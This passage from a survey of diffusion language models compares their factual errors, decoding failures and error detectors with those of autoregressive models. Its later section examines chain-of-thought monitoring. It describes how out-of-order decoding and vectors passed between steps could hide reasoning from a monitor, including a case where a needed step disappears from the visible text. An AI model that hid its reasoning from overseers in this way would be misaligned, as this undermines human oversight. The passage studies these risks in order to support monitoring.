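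This measure misses positions that the decoder reopened and then filled with the same token. Asaria and colleagues counted every time DiffusionGemma reopened a position after accepting a token there, and found 4,524 cases in 600 generated texts. The median was two per text, and 220 texts had none, so a minority of texts account for most of the cases.

Neither study checked whether the changes were improvements. In Mann and colleagues' tests with normal decoding, 14 of DiffusionGemma's 164 HumanEval+ programs and 27 of LLaDA 2.1 mini's were still wrong after the models had finished revising them.

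## Factual errors and accuracy against matched autoregressive models

Diffusion models have mostly made more factual errors than comparable autoregressive models, though the gap narrows when the two models are more alike. On a test of short factual questions, LLaDA was wrong on 95.13% of the questions it attempted, compared with 85.94% for LLaMA3 8B. Dream was wrong on 92.54%, compared with 89.06% for Qwen2.5 7B, the autoregressive model whose weights Dream started from.

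### What a matched pair controls

How often a model gets facts wrong depends on its size, its training data and any later fine-tuning, as well as on how it writes. If two models differ in all of these, comparing them reveals little about diffusion. A matched pair keeps some of them the same:

| Comparison | What is the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA and LLaMA3 8B | Size, and roughly the architecture | Training data and its amount, training task, decoding |
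| Dream and Qwen2.5 7B | Architecture and starting weights | Dream's further training, decoding |
| DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 | Architecture and starting weights | DiffusionGemma's further training, decoding |
| One model decoded in two ways | All the weights | Decoding |

LLaDA and LLaMA3 are less closely matched than they appear. LLaMA3 was trained on more than six times as much text, so any obscure fact had far more chances to appear in its training data. Dream started from Qwen's weights, but diffusion training may have erased some of what Qwen had learned. Only the last comparison leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

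### Short questions, long answers and invented names

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, measured hallucination, meaning fluent statements that are false or unsupported, in the LLaDA and Dream pairs. They adapted three tasks from a benchmark called HalluLens:

- PreciseWikiQA: 5,000 short questions about facts from Wikipedia, with 256 positions for the answer.
- LongWiki: 250 requests for a longer text of up to 1,024 tokens. The test splits each text into single claims and checks them against the Wikipedia article.
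- NonExistentRefusal: questions about 2,000 invented species and medicines. The right response is to say that there is no such thing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, an autoregressive model, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Three people checked a sample, and their majority verdict matched Gemini's in 87.8% of cases. All four tested models were base models, without instruction tuning, and ran at temperature zero. The diffusion models used one decoding step per position and did not decode in blocks.

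| Percent | LLaMA3 8B | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short questions** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 28.72 | 21.40 | 18.12 | 26.96 |
| Answered correctly | 10.30 | 3.92 | 9.06 | 6.04 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 85.94 | 95.13 | 89.06 | 92.54 |
| **Long answers** | | | | |
| Claims that the article supports | 40.8 | 27.1 | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| **Invented names** | | | | |
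| Accepted as real | 73.35 | 87.10 | 94.05 | 98.50 |

The diffusion model does worse in both pairs on all three tasks. On short questions, LLaDA trails LLaMA3 by 9 points, while Dream trails Qwen by only 3.5. This difference is consistent with much of LLaDA's gap coming from its smaller training set, so the Dream pair is the better guide to how much diffusion lowers accuracy.

The error rate for short questions excludes questions a model declined to answer. Out of 100 questions, Qwen gave about 73 wrong answers and 9 right ones, and Dream gave about 67 wrong and 6 right. Dream made fewer false statements overall because it declined more often. All four error rates are very high, so none of these base models would be a safe source for such facts.

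Guo and Tan attribute part of the gap to the lack of remasking, since an early mistake stays in the text and distorts later predictions. But an autoregressive model can't revise its earlier tokens either, so the lack of remasking can't by itself explain why the diffusion models did worse. Guo and Tan did not test any model that remasks or edits tokens. They also note that the models had not been trained to fill rows as long as 1,024 positions at once, and that decoding in blocks might give different results.

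The results for instruction-tuned models are mixed. LLaDA Instruct and Dream Instruct again made more errors on short questions than their autoregressive counterparts, by 14 and 6 points. But LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer 16-billion-parameter model, got 89.9% of its attempted answers wrong, compared with 90.6% for Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it started from. It also accepted only 39% of the invented names, while Ling accepted 80%. This lower rate may reflect a learned habit more than better knowledge, because 564 of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals used the same stock phrase. Dream Instruct often refused to discuss medicines at all, which suggests that safety training may carry over imperfectly to free-order generation.

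### More steps, and the order of writing

Guo and Tan also varied the number of steps on LongWiki from 128 to 1,024. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number that are. LLaDA's score stayed at about 0.27, while Dream's rose with every increase in steps.

They attribute the difference to decoding order. After 16 of 1,024 steps on a text about the Teton Range, LLaDA had written the start of the first sentence from left to right, while Dream had already placed the word "Park" further on, with masks in between. LLaDA's decoder commits a fixed number of the most probable tokens per step, and these are usually the next words in the sentence. Dream's decoder chooses tokens by entropy and doesn't commit a fixed number per step. They think extra steps make little difference to LLaDA because it still writes almost from left to right, whereas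 Dream can use them to draw on context from both sides.

This explanation is plausible but untested, since Guo and Tan did not swap the two rules between the models. It also makes LLaDA's flat score hard to explain. With 128 steps, LLaDA commits eight tokens at a time. If these are neighbours, independence errors should be common, and committing one token per step should have raised the score.

One possible reason is that a test of facts can miss damage to the language. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, had models describe 500 photographs in up to 128 tokens. One was LaViDa, a vision-language model with versions built on LLaDA and Dream. When they cut the steps for the LLaDA version from 128 to 64, the share of its captions with a language error rose from 3.0% to 87.6%, but the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture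 rose only from 18.4% to 18.9%.

They also ran two models from left to right, one token per step, with the same weights. GPT-4o-mini judged the language:

| Percent | Objects not in the picture | Captions with a language error |
|---|---|---|
| Dimple, usual order | 19.59 | 13.8 |
| Dimple, left to right | 16.23 | 2.0 |
| LaVida on LLaDA, usual order | 18.43 | 3.0 |
| LaViDa on LLaDA, left to right | 17.50 | 1.2 |

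Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that decoding order governs fluency but hardly affects hallucination. That seems right for LaViDa, but Dimple's drop of 3.4 points is about two thirds of its gap to LLaVA-Next, an autoregressive model that trained on the same data and scored 14.50%. Diffusion models don't always do worse on this test. Dream-VL, another diffusion model, had the lowest rate of all ten models, 11.69%, though it also wrote shorter captions than any of the autoregressive models.

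### DiffusionGemma in both modes

Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* has the broadest comparison of this kind. DiffusionGemma has the same architecture as Gemma 4, so it can also generate text left to right. The report therefore gives three sets of scores: DiffusionGemma with diffusion decoding, DiffusionGemma with left-to-right decoding, and Gemma 4. The difference between the first two shows the effect of the decoding method, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of changing the weights during conversion.

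| Score (%), with reasoning switched on | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (varied reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
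| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service agent) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| IFEval | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Average of all 19 percentage scores | 72.8 | 77.4 | 81.6 |

The average gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 is 8.8 points, of which 4.6 come from decoding and 4.2 from the changed weights. The left-to-right mode scores higher than the diffusion mode on every test except IFEval, even though the last stage of training optimized the diffusion mode.

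The split varies by task. On AIME and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, most of the loss comes from diffusion decoding. On MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, which depend more on knowledge, at least three quarters of it comes from the conversion. With reasoning switched off, the total gap is again 8.8 points, but decoding accounts for only 2.3 of them. Diffusion decoding therefore seems to harm long chains of reasoning much more than the recall of facts, though none of these tests measures hallucination directly.

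The comparison doesn't show which part of diffusion decoding causes the loss in accuracy. The two modes differ in decoding order, in the number of tokens per pass (about 20 for diffusion, one for left-to-right), and in attention, which covers later positions on the canvas only in diffusion mode. Answers were also shorter in diffusion mode, averaging 4,001 tokens with reasoning on seven of the tests, compared with 5,184 in left-to-right mode and 7,207 for Gemma 4. Some of the loss may come from shorter reasoning, which Google lists among the model's limitations.

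Google gives several other reasons for the gap to Gemma 4. The model had no diffusion pre-training, its fine-tuning was fairly short, and its last training stage was meant to make it faster. It also inherited design choices and a data mixture made for an autoregressive model. More steps would probably not help much, because scores on GPQA and LiveCodeBench rose up to 48 steps and improved little after that.

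One of the 19 scores is misleadingly low. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, DiffusionGemma scored 54.3% with reasoning and 66.0% without it. Google explains that the model sometimes fails to mark the end of its reasoning, even when the reasoning is correct. Leaving this test out hardly changes the split between decoding and weights.

In Google's tests, Inception's Mercury 2 scored higher than Gemma 4 on AIME (91.7%) and LiveCodeBench (79.4%) but much lower on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (48.9%). A diffusion model can evidently reach such scores, but without a matched autoregressive model, we can't tell how much diffusion raised or lowered them.

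### Three ways an answer breaks down

Some of the errors that Guo and Tan found are easy to see, because the text itself falls apart. They describe three types:

- Premature termination: the answer stops before it is complete. Asked about an invented medicine, a model wrote "Atrich-l liquid is a to treat otototototototitis" and then an end token. Guo and Tan suggest that the beginning and end of a text can form separately and then fail to join up, so the model breaks off.
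- Incomplete denoising: fragments or repeated syllables stand where there should be words. An answer about a debate in the philosophy of mathematics consisted of "erserserser" over and over. The suggested cause is that the model commits meaningless tokens late in the row, often when the question is about something rare, and then tries to fit the rest of the text to them.
- Context intrusion: the text switches to an unrelated subject. After giving the common name of a mushroom, one answer went on to explain how to find the area of a triangle. Here the model may have committed a common token, such as a number or a programming keyword, far ahead, and then written a path towards it.

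Guo and Tan had annotators label 200 faulty outputs, with more than one label allowed:

| Share of faulty outputs (%) | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | 18 | 13 |
| Incomplete denoising | 60 | 44 |
| Context intrusion | 38 | 58 |

Dream's higher rate of context intrusion is consistent with the proposed explanation that its freer decoding order fills in more tokens long before the text around them. However, this explanation comes from reading outputs, and no experiment tests it.

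The percentages don't show how often a model gives faulty answers, because the sample contained only faulty outputs. Guo and Tan call the three types unique to diffusion, but they did not label the autoregressive models' outputs in the same way. A base autoregressive model can also continue into unrelated text after answering a question. A diffusion model is more likely to do this when it has 256 positions, because it has to fill them all.

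### Why end tokens take over

The cause of early stopping is better understood in instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning pads short answers with end tokens, so LLaDA Instruct tends to fill its answer with them unless it decodes in blocks. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) found that as LLaDA was given more masked positions to fill, the average length of its answers up to the first end token fell, and in extreme cases the answers were almost empty.

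This can happen even if every prediction is right. Suppose answers have between 1 and 200 tokens, all lengths are equally likely, and the row has 512 positions. Everything after position 200 is certain to be padding, so a decoder that starts with its most confident predictions puts end tokens there first. If all positions after m hold end tokens, the answer has at most m tokens, and the probability that position m is padding too is

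> (m − 1) / m

The model's confidence in an end token is 0.995 at position 200, 0.99 at position 100 and still 0.90 at position 10. If its confidence in its best guess for the first word is 0.6, the decoder keeps adding end tokens from right to left until only two positions remain. A real model can use the prompt to narrow the range of plausible lengths, but the same process would push the answer towards the shortest length in that range.

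*VoidPadding* (2026) observed these two stages in a run with a single block of 512 positions. End tokens first appeared at the end of the row and then spread left. When the researchers blocked the other positions from attending to the end tokens already in place, the spread stopped and the model reached the correct answer. An autoregressive model doesn't have this problem because its earlier positions never attend to the padding.

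Blocks reduce the problem but don't always remove it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a model that filled whole blocks of 64 positions with end tokens, working backwards from the last position. Its developers solved this by forbidding the padding token during generation and marking the end of an answer with a different token. *VoidPadding* proposes a similar separation in training, with one token for padding and another for the end of the answer.

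Other methods choose the length before or during decoding. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui (2026), in *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models*, treat length as a survival problem, in which the text either ends at each position or survives to the next. They estimate the length from the model's probabilities for the end token, which made decoding up to seven times faster without losing accuracy. *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (2026) also crops the row to a predicted length. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes some newer models that have no fixed row and can insert and delete tokens, so the text grows or shrinks during decoding.

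End tokens may also have distorted some of the factual tests. On LongWiki, Dream Instruct produced only 23 claims, compared with 13,281 for Qwen Instruct. The article supported 95% of Dream's claims, but there were too few to be good evidence of accuracy. One answer ended after "Acton Town station, designed by Charles Holden,". Guo and Tan attribute the low count to refusals and empty outputs. If they used the same setting as for the base models, a row of 1,024 positions not divided into blocks, end-token padding could explain many of the empty outputs.

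### Spotting errors in the decoding trace

Most of a masked diffusion model's predictions do not appear in the final text. In *TraceDet*, Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the full record of these predictions can reveal wrong answers. They saw three patterns: some runs mixed true and false content, some switched between contradictory guesses, and some kept the same wrong answer throughout.

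Their detector takes the entropy at each position and step as input. One part selects the steps that help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a training penalty discourages it from keeping too many. Another part uses those steps to classify the answer. The detector needs labelled examples for training but only one run of the model per answer.

The usual score for such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages over three sets of questions, with 64 and 128 steps:

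| AUROC (%) | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy over the run | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| Best earlier method (EigenScore) | 63.2 | 69.8 |
| TraceDet | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| TRE | 82.7 | 81.1 |

Each test set had only 200 questions, and for two of the three sets another language model labelled the wrong answers. Its labels matched those of human judges in 90% and 84% of cases, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is more accurate.

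The last row needs no training. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, count a token's entropy only at the step when the decoder commits it, and give later steps more weight:

> TRE = Σₜ (t/T) · (sum of the entropies of the tokens committed at step t)

Here T is the total number of steps. A token with an entropy of 2 nats adds 2 to the score if the decoder commits it at the last step, but only 0.5 a quarter of the way through. In Weng and colleagues' examples, false names often appear late and with high entropy.

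The weighting matters less than the choice of tokens. For LLaDA, weighting all steps equally lowered the result from 82.2% to 81.1% on one set of questions and from 85.6% to 85.1% on another, and made no difference on the third. TRE also adds up entropies without dividing by the number of tokens, so a long, rambling answer scores higher than a short one. Part of its success may therefore come from detecting answer length.

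Tokens committed late are less reliable in image descriptions too. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that, over 128 decoding steps, LaViDa committed words for objects that were not in the picture 22 to 26 steps later than words for real ones. The commit step alone detected these errors with an AUROC of 69.9% for the LLaDA version and 66.7% for the Dream version, compared with 61.0% and 62.6% for the token's confidence. Combining the two added almost nothing. The signals overlap because a decoder that fills easy positions first leaves the uncertain ones until last.

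These detectors are still too weak to rely on alone. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 82.7% would have to flag about 31% of the right answers to catch 80% of the wrong ones. With an AUROC of 72%, it would have to flag about half of the right answers.

Errors are hardest to catch when the model shows no uncertainty. Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave LaViDa multiple-choice questions about bird species in which the right option was shorter than the others. The LLaDA version got only 6.4% right because it favored long options. Its top choice at the first step was also its final answer in 97.3% of cases, so the later steps gave almost no sign of uncertainty. *DynHD* (2026) compares how uncertainty changes during decoding with the pattern a trained model predicts for that question, which may help when the level of uncertainty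 alone is not informative.

### Confidence and calibration

A good AUROC only means that a score ranks answers well. A model is calibrated if its confidence also has the right size, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into groups by confidence:

> ECE = Σ over groups (answers in the group / N) · |share correct − average confidence|

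*Unsure but Certain* (2026) measures calibration error and AUROC separately in its tests of LLaDA and Dream, with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 as autoregressive controls. It takes the geometric mean of the token confidences as the confidence of an answer. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 right has an error of 0.3. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so halving the confidence of every answer would change the calibration error but not the AUROC.

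Most diffusion decoders use the model's confidence to decide which tokens to commit next, so calibration affects the generated text as well as how well confidence predicts errors. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore changes the decoding order to account for uncertainty about the model's weights, and measures calibration error alongside accuracy on mathematics and code.

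Even a well-calibrated token probability is not the probability that a statement is true. In image descriptions from the LLaDA version of LaViDa, object words had an average confidence of about 0.6, yet 81% of them named something in the picture. If a photograph shows a sofa, the model may split its probability between "sofa" and "couch", and either word would be correct.

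## The order of reasoning and what a monitor can see

Some prompts require the answer before the explanation. An autoregressive model then has to choose the answer before writing any reasoning, while a masked diffusion model can leave the answer blank and fill in the reasoning first. In one test, putting the answer first cut accuracy from 91.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, but only from 69.0% to 57.3% for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model. Because a masked diffusion model can write out of order, the finished text doesn't show the order in which it was written, which is a problem for anyone who monitors the model by reading its reasoning.

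### Asking for the answer first

Answer-first formats are common. Business reports often put the conclusion before the arguments. Software may also require a model to output structured data with the fields in a fixed order, such as a total before the items that add up to it.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA Instruct, Dream and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct the same problems with two prompts, one asking for the reasoning and then the answer, the other for the reverse. The two diffusion models filled 256 positions in a single block, one per step, using low-confidence remasking.

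The paper reports that answering first lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 67% for Qwen, 46% for Dream and 4% for LLaDA, compared with reasoning first. It is unclear whether these are relative drops or percentage points, because the paper's chart gives the gaps as 67%, 46% and 2%. LLaDA's two figures agree if the chart uses percentage points, since 2 points out of about 57 is roughly 4%. But Qwen scored about 23% when answering first, so a gap of 67 points would mean a fall from 90%, which is a relative drop of 74% rather than 67%. The ranking of the three models is the same either way.

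Yu and colleagues attribute Dream's large drop to its autoregressive starting weights, though Dream and LLaDA also differ in their training data.

Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA to separate finding the relevant numbers from calculating with them, which GSM8K doesn't do. Each of its 1,000 problems has a passage of about 1,000 tokens, with three or four numbers given in sentences like "The secret key X is 7" and hidden among irrelevant ones. The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula. The formulas get harder across the four difficulty levels, D1 to D4, while the search stays much the same.

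### Hard answers wait

LLaDA's average confidence in the answer tokens was about 0.99 at D1 and 0.55 at D4. A decoder that fills confident positions first therefore leaves a hard answer until late, wherever it stands in the text. As a control, Yu and colleagues made the same network commit its tokens from left to right. The table gives the average step, out of 256, at which the whole answer was in place. It also gives the step by which the model's predictions for the rest of the text listed the hidden numbers almost correctly, and the accuracy when answering first:

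| Level | Formula | Answer committed, low-confidence remasking | Answer committed, left to right | Numbers listed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87 | 99% |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 | 49 | about 55% |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 | 63 | about 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 | 20 | 1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that masked diffusion models reason before they answer, even when told to answer first. Their figures support this only for the harder problems. At D1 the answer was almost always right, and it was final at step 10, long before the numbers it depends on appeared in the predictions. The network must have found and added those numbers internally, and most of the written explanation came afterwards. D1 and D2 make up 63% of the problems and more than four fifths of LLaDA's correct answers, so committing to an answer late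 can't explain most of its success.

A comparison of decoding rules on the same test points the same way:

| Accuracy on ReasonOrderQA (%) | Reasoning first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, margin | 74.7 | 60.0 | 19.7 |
| LLaDA, low-confidence remasking | 69.0 | 57.3 | 17.0 |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4 | 54.5 | 9.8 |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1 | 51.1 | 15.0 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 | 26.3 |
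| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.8 | 29.4 | 68.0 |

When LLaDA has to commit its answer within roughly the first 14 steps, it still scores 47.2%, well above Qwen. Low-confidence remasking adds another 10 points, so the order of commitment explains part of its advantage over Qwen, but something else in the model explains more of it. Yu and colleagues suggest that bidirectional attention lets the network use its internal estimates for later positions while those positions are still masked.

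### When waiting doesn't help

The advantage depends on the answer being clearly harder to predict than the working. At D2, both are about equally hard to predict, so the decoder commits the answer early, and accuracy hardly improves after step 20. At D3, accuracy rises from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end.

Delaying the answer also can't make up for a model's lack of ability. At D4, the decoder delayed the answer by about 200 steps, and LLaDA still solved only one of 109 problems.

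Longer rows of masks also weaken the effect. With 64 positions, the model's predictions listed the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps at every level, compared with 20 to 87 steps for 256 positions. Yu and colleagues see this as a dilemma because hard problems need room for long reasoning.

In this set-up, LLaDA scores only about 55% on GSM8K and 20% on MATH-500, whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. In other tests it reached about 78% on GSM8K when it decoded in blocks of 32 tokens. But decoding in blocks would probably remove its advantage when the answer comes first, because it would have to finish the block containing the answer before starting on most of the reasoning. When the output format isn't fixed, asking an autoregressive model to reason first gives much better results.

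### Answers printed last but written first

A model can also commit its answer before much of the reasoning printed above it. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when each token was committed in ordinary responses, which end with the answer. They call a response answer-first if the answer was in place before half of the reasoning above it. On MATH-500, with 512 positions and no blocks, 73.9% of LLaDA's responses were answer-first. The answer was typically in place 23% of the way through the run.

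Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt is meant to make a model reason before answering, but on GSM8K it raised LLaDA's share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5% and lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%.

The order in which LLaDA writes its reasoning and answer depends heavily on the length of the row. On MATH-500, it wrote about 77% of its reasoning after the answer with 512 positions, but only 2% with 1,024. Yeom and colleagues also tried a decoder that can fill only the 16 positions starting from the leftmost mask. It raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.6% with 512 positions and made almost no difference with 1,024. Dream wrote only 1 to 2% of its reasoning after the answer at any length.

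These comparisons don't show that an early answer causes errors, since harder problems might produce both. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 640 multiple-choice versions of GSM8K problems. Each response had a reserved position for the letter of the answer, after 280 positions for reasoning. In one condition, the decoder could not fill the answer position until step 140. In another, it had to leave open a reasoning position that it would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer:

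| Accuracy (%) | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 86.7 | 87.5 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning position delayed | 87.5 | 88.4 | 55.8 |
| Answer position delayed | 90.0 | 90.6 | 69.7 |

Delaying the answer helps all three models more than delaying another token does. Dream gains most, although it rarely answers early in free text. When a position is reserved for the answer, Dream fills it within the first few steps, so the response format affects the decoding order as much as the model does.

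With no delay, LLaDA committed its answer after about 2% of the run and was still right 86.7% of the time. The wrong options came from other problems, so they were easier to rule out, but guessing would score only about 25%. The network can evidently solve many of these problems with almost no written reasoning.

### Predictions that settle before they are committed

The model may settle on an answer before the step at which it commits to it. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined LLaDA's leading predictions for positions that were still masked, using only GSM8K problems that the model went on to solve. With low-confidence remasking in blocks of 32, the correct answer had appeared as the leading prediction by the halfway point in 24.2% of cases. Adding "Answer:" after the masked positions raised this to 75.8%, and filling positions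 at random without blocks gave 97.2%.

These figures count the first time the right answer appears, even if the prediction changes later. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, used a stricter measure, the step after which the leading prediction stays the same as the model's final answer. They tested LaViDa on three sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, with 128 positions in one block and 64 steps. The answer settled after an average of one to six steps, when 89 to 98% of the positions before it were still masked. The decoder committed it 7 to 17 steps later. Wrong answers settled about as early as right ones.

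With blocks of eight, only 1.7% of the earlier positions were still masked when the answer settled. Part of that change comes from the measurement, because Kim and Choi could not observe the answer position until its block opened. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8% because fewer responses contained a recognizable answer. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) found that multimodal models also tend to answer early, and instead penalizes late positions during the early steps.

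### What chain-of-thought monitoring relies on

Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before their answer. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The text is useful only if it contains the reasoning that led to the answer. If the model wrote the explanation after settling on an answer, the text may not show how the model reached that answer.

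Autoregressive models can also settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes this behavior and looks for the "pre-committed answer" in the models' internal activations. Part of this check is easier with a masked diffusion model, because its decoding record shows whether the answer was written before the reasoning, though not when the network finished the calculation internally.

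The main argument for monitoring is that hard problems force a model to write down its reasoning. A single pass through the network can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, an autoregressive model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back in.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the largest number of calculations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out between two points where people can read its state. Each calculation is a simple operation with at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of 3, because four additions can run at once, then two, then one.

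Every token in an autoregressive model is readable, so the depth count restarts at each token and covers only one pass. The upper bound on this depth for Gemma 4 is 21,235. A model that passed unreadable vectors from one pass to the next could reason over many passes without producing readable text, and its depth would grow with each pass.

### What passes from one step to the next

A basic masked diffusion model passes only tokens and masks from one step to the next, because the decoder discards every prediction it does not commit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a diffusion model that passes on only tokens has the opaque serial depth of a single pass, if people can read those tokens.

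DiffusionGemma also passes on vectors, the blend of likely tokens at each position described earlier. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between steps:

| | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
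| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, the ratio would be between seven and ten.

To find out which row applies, Engels and colleagues reduced the blend at each position to its most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Performance on tests of code, mathematics and science didn't drop when they kept only the top eight tokens, or when they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03. The model therefore doesn't seem to need any information hidden in the thousands of unlikely tokens.

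The remaining tokens could still be a private code, so Engels and colleagues checked what they were in responses to 800 real user prompts. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at that position or one up to ten positions away. With the 0.03 cut-off, more than 85% of tokens met this criterion even in the first steps. The criterion is loose, but a random token would rarely meet it, because it admits at most about 1,100 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

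With the top-eight rule, many tokens in the late steps had no such explanation. Engels and colleagues think most are noise, since by then the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven have little probability, but they can't rule out that some carry hidden reasoning. Both restrictions also keep the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens, so the model still passes on more than a list of words.

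A masked model such as LLaDA seems to have an opaque serial depth close to that of an autoregressive model of the same size, since it passes no vectors between steps that would need interpreting. This is an inference from its design, because Engels and colleagues studied only DiffusionGemma. A low depth also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. On the easiest ReasonOrderQA problems, a reader who stopped LLaDA at step 11 would see a finished answer and mostly masks elsewhere.

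### How well a monitor does

Engels and colleagues also tested monitoring directly, using Guan and colleagues' 2025 evaluations. Some add a hint to a question and test whether a monitor can tell from the response that the hint changed the model's reasoning. Others use problems that require a known theorem and test whether the monitor can find the theorem in the model's working.

Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, which would normally make monitoring harder, so the comparison may understate how readable its text is. But only six of the twelve data sets allowed a comparison. On five of the others, at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change in the prompt. On the last, which tests whether a model lies about completing a task, DiffusionGemma never lied.

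The responses also spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma generates autoregressively, one after another. The result therefore provides little evidence about reasoning that fits on one canvas, where the model can work in any order.

### Reasoning out of order on one canvas

Engels and colleagues examined single canvases in a series of case studies. In one, they asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. At step 4, the model's leading prediction was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the square roots of the two limits and changed the answer to 8, which is right if 400 itself doesn't count. One step before the 9 appeared, its predictions had been a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a one-digit answer.

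The model sometimes fails to correct an early answer, especially when a different one would need more or fewer tokens and shift the rest of the text. In code, it often wrote the function's name and main loop first, then the variables' starting values and the comments.

The most worrying case for monitoring is when a necessary step disappears from the output. Engels and colleagues asked for a sequence in which each number is the sum of earlier ones, with any final digit 3 replaced by the word "Gold". After 5 and 8, the model has to print 13 as "1Gold" but still use 13 to get 21. In successful runs, DiffusionGemma often wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do this task without writing out its reasoning.

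These are selected examples, and Engels and colleagues did not measure how common such behavior is. Asaria and colleagues measured the order in which DiffusionGemma's tokens were accepted in 600 responses, using a correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right order and 0 when order is unrelated to position. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended prompts. It was about zero for structured data, but the decoder accepted 72% of those token pairs in the same step, so there was little order to measure. Text order therefore only partly indicates the order in which DiffusionGemma writes.

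Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that diffusion models could lose some of the value of a chain of thought even if their depth stays low. A readable state shows what the model has at one moment, while a good chain of thought also explains how each step leads to the next. *Beyond Surface Reasoning* (2025) argues that filling in many tokens at once fundamentally conflicts with reasoning that has to proceed in order.

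Engels and colleagues caution that their results may depend on how Google built and trained DiffusionGemma. Its design pushes the vectors towards the representations of ordinary tokens, and other designs may not. A larger canvas would leave more room for complex reasoning out of order. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could also make the vectors harder to read, because it can train the model to use them for something other than guessing words.

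Monitoring the intermediate predictions would also take a lot of compute, since a monitor would have to read several likely tokens per position at every step. Engels and colleagues did not test whether a monitor catches more when it can read these predictions.
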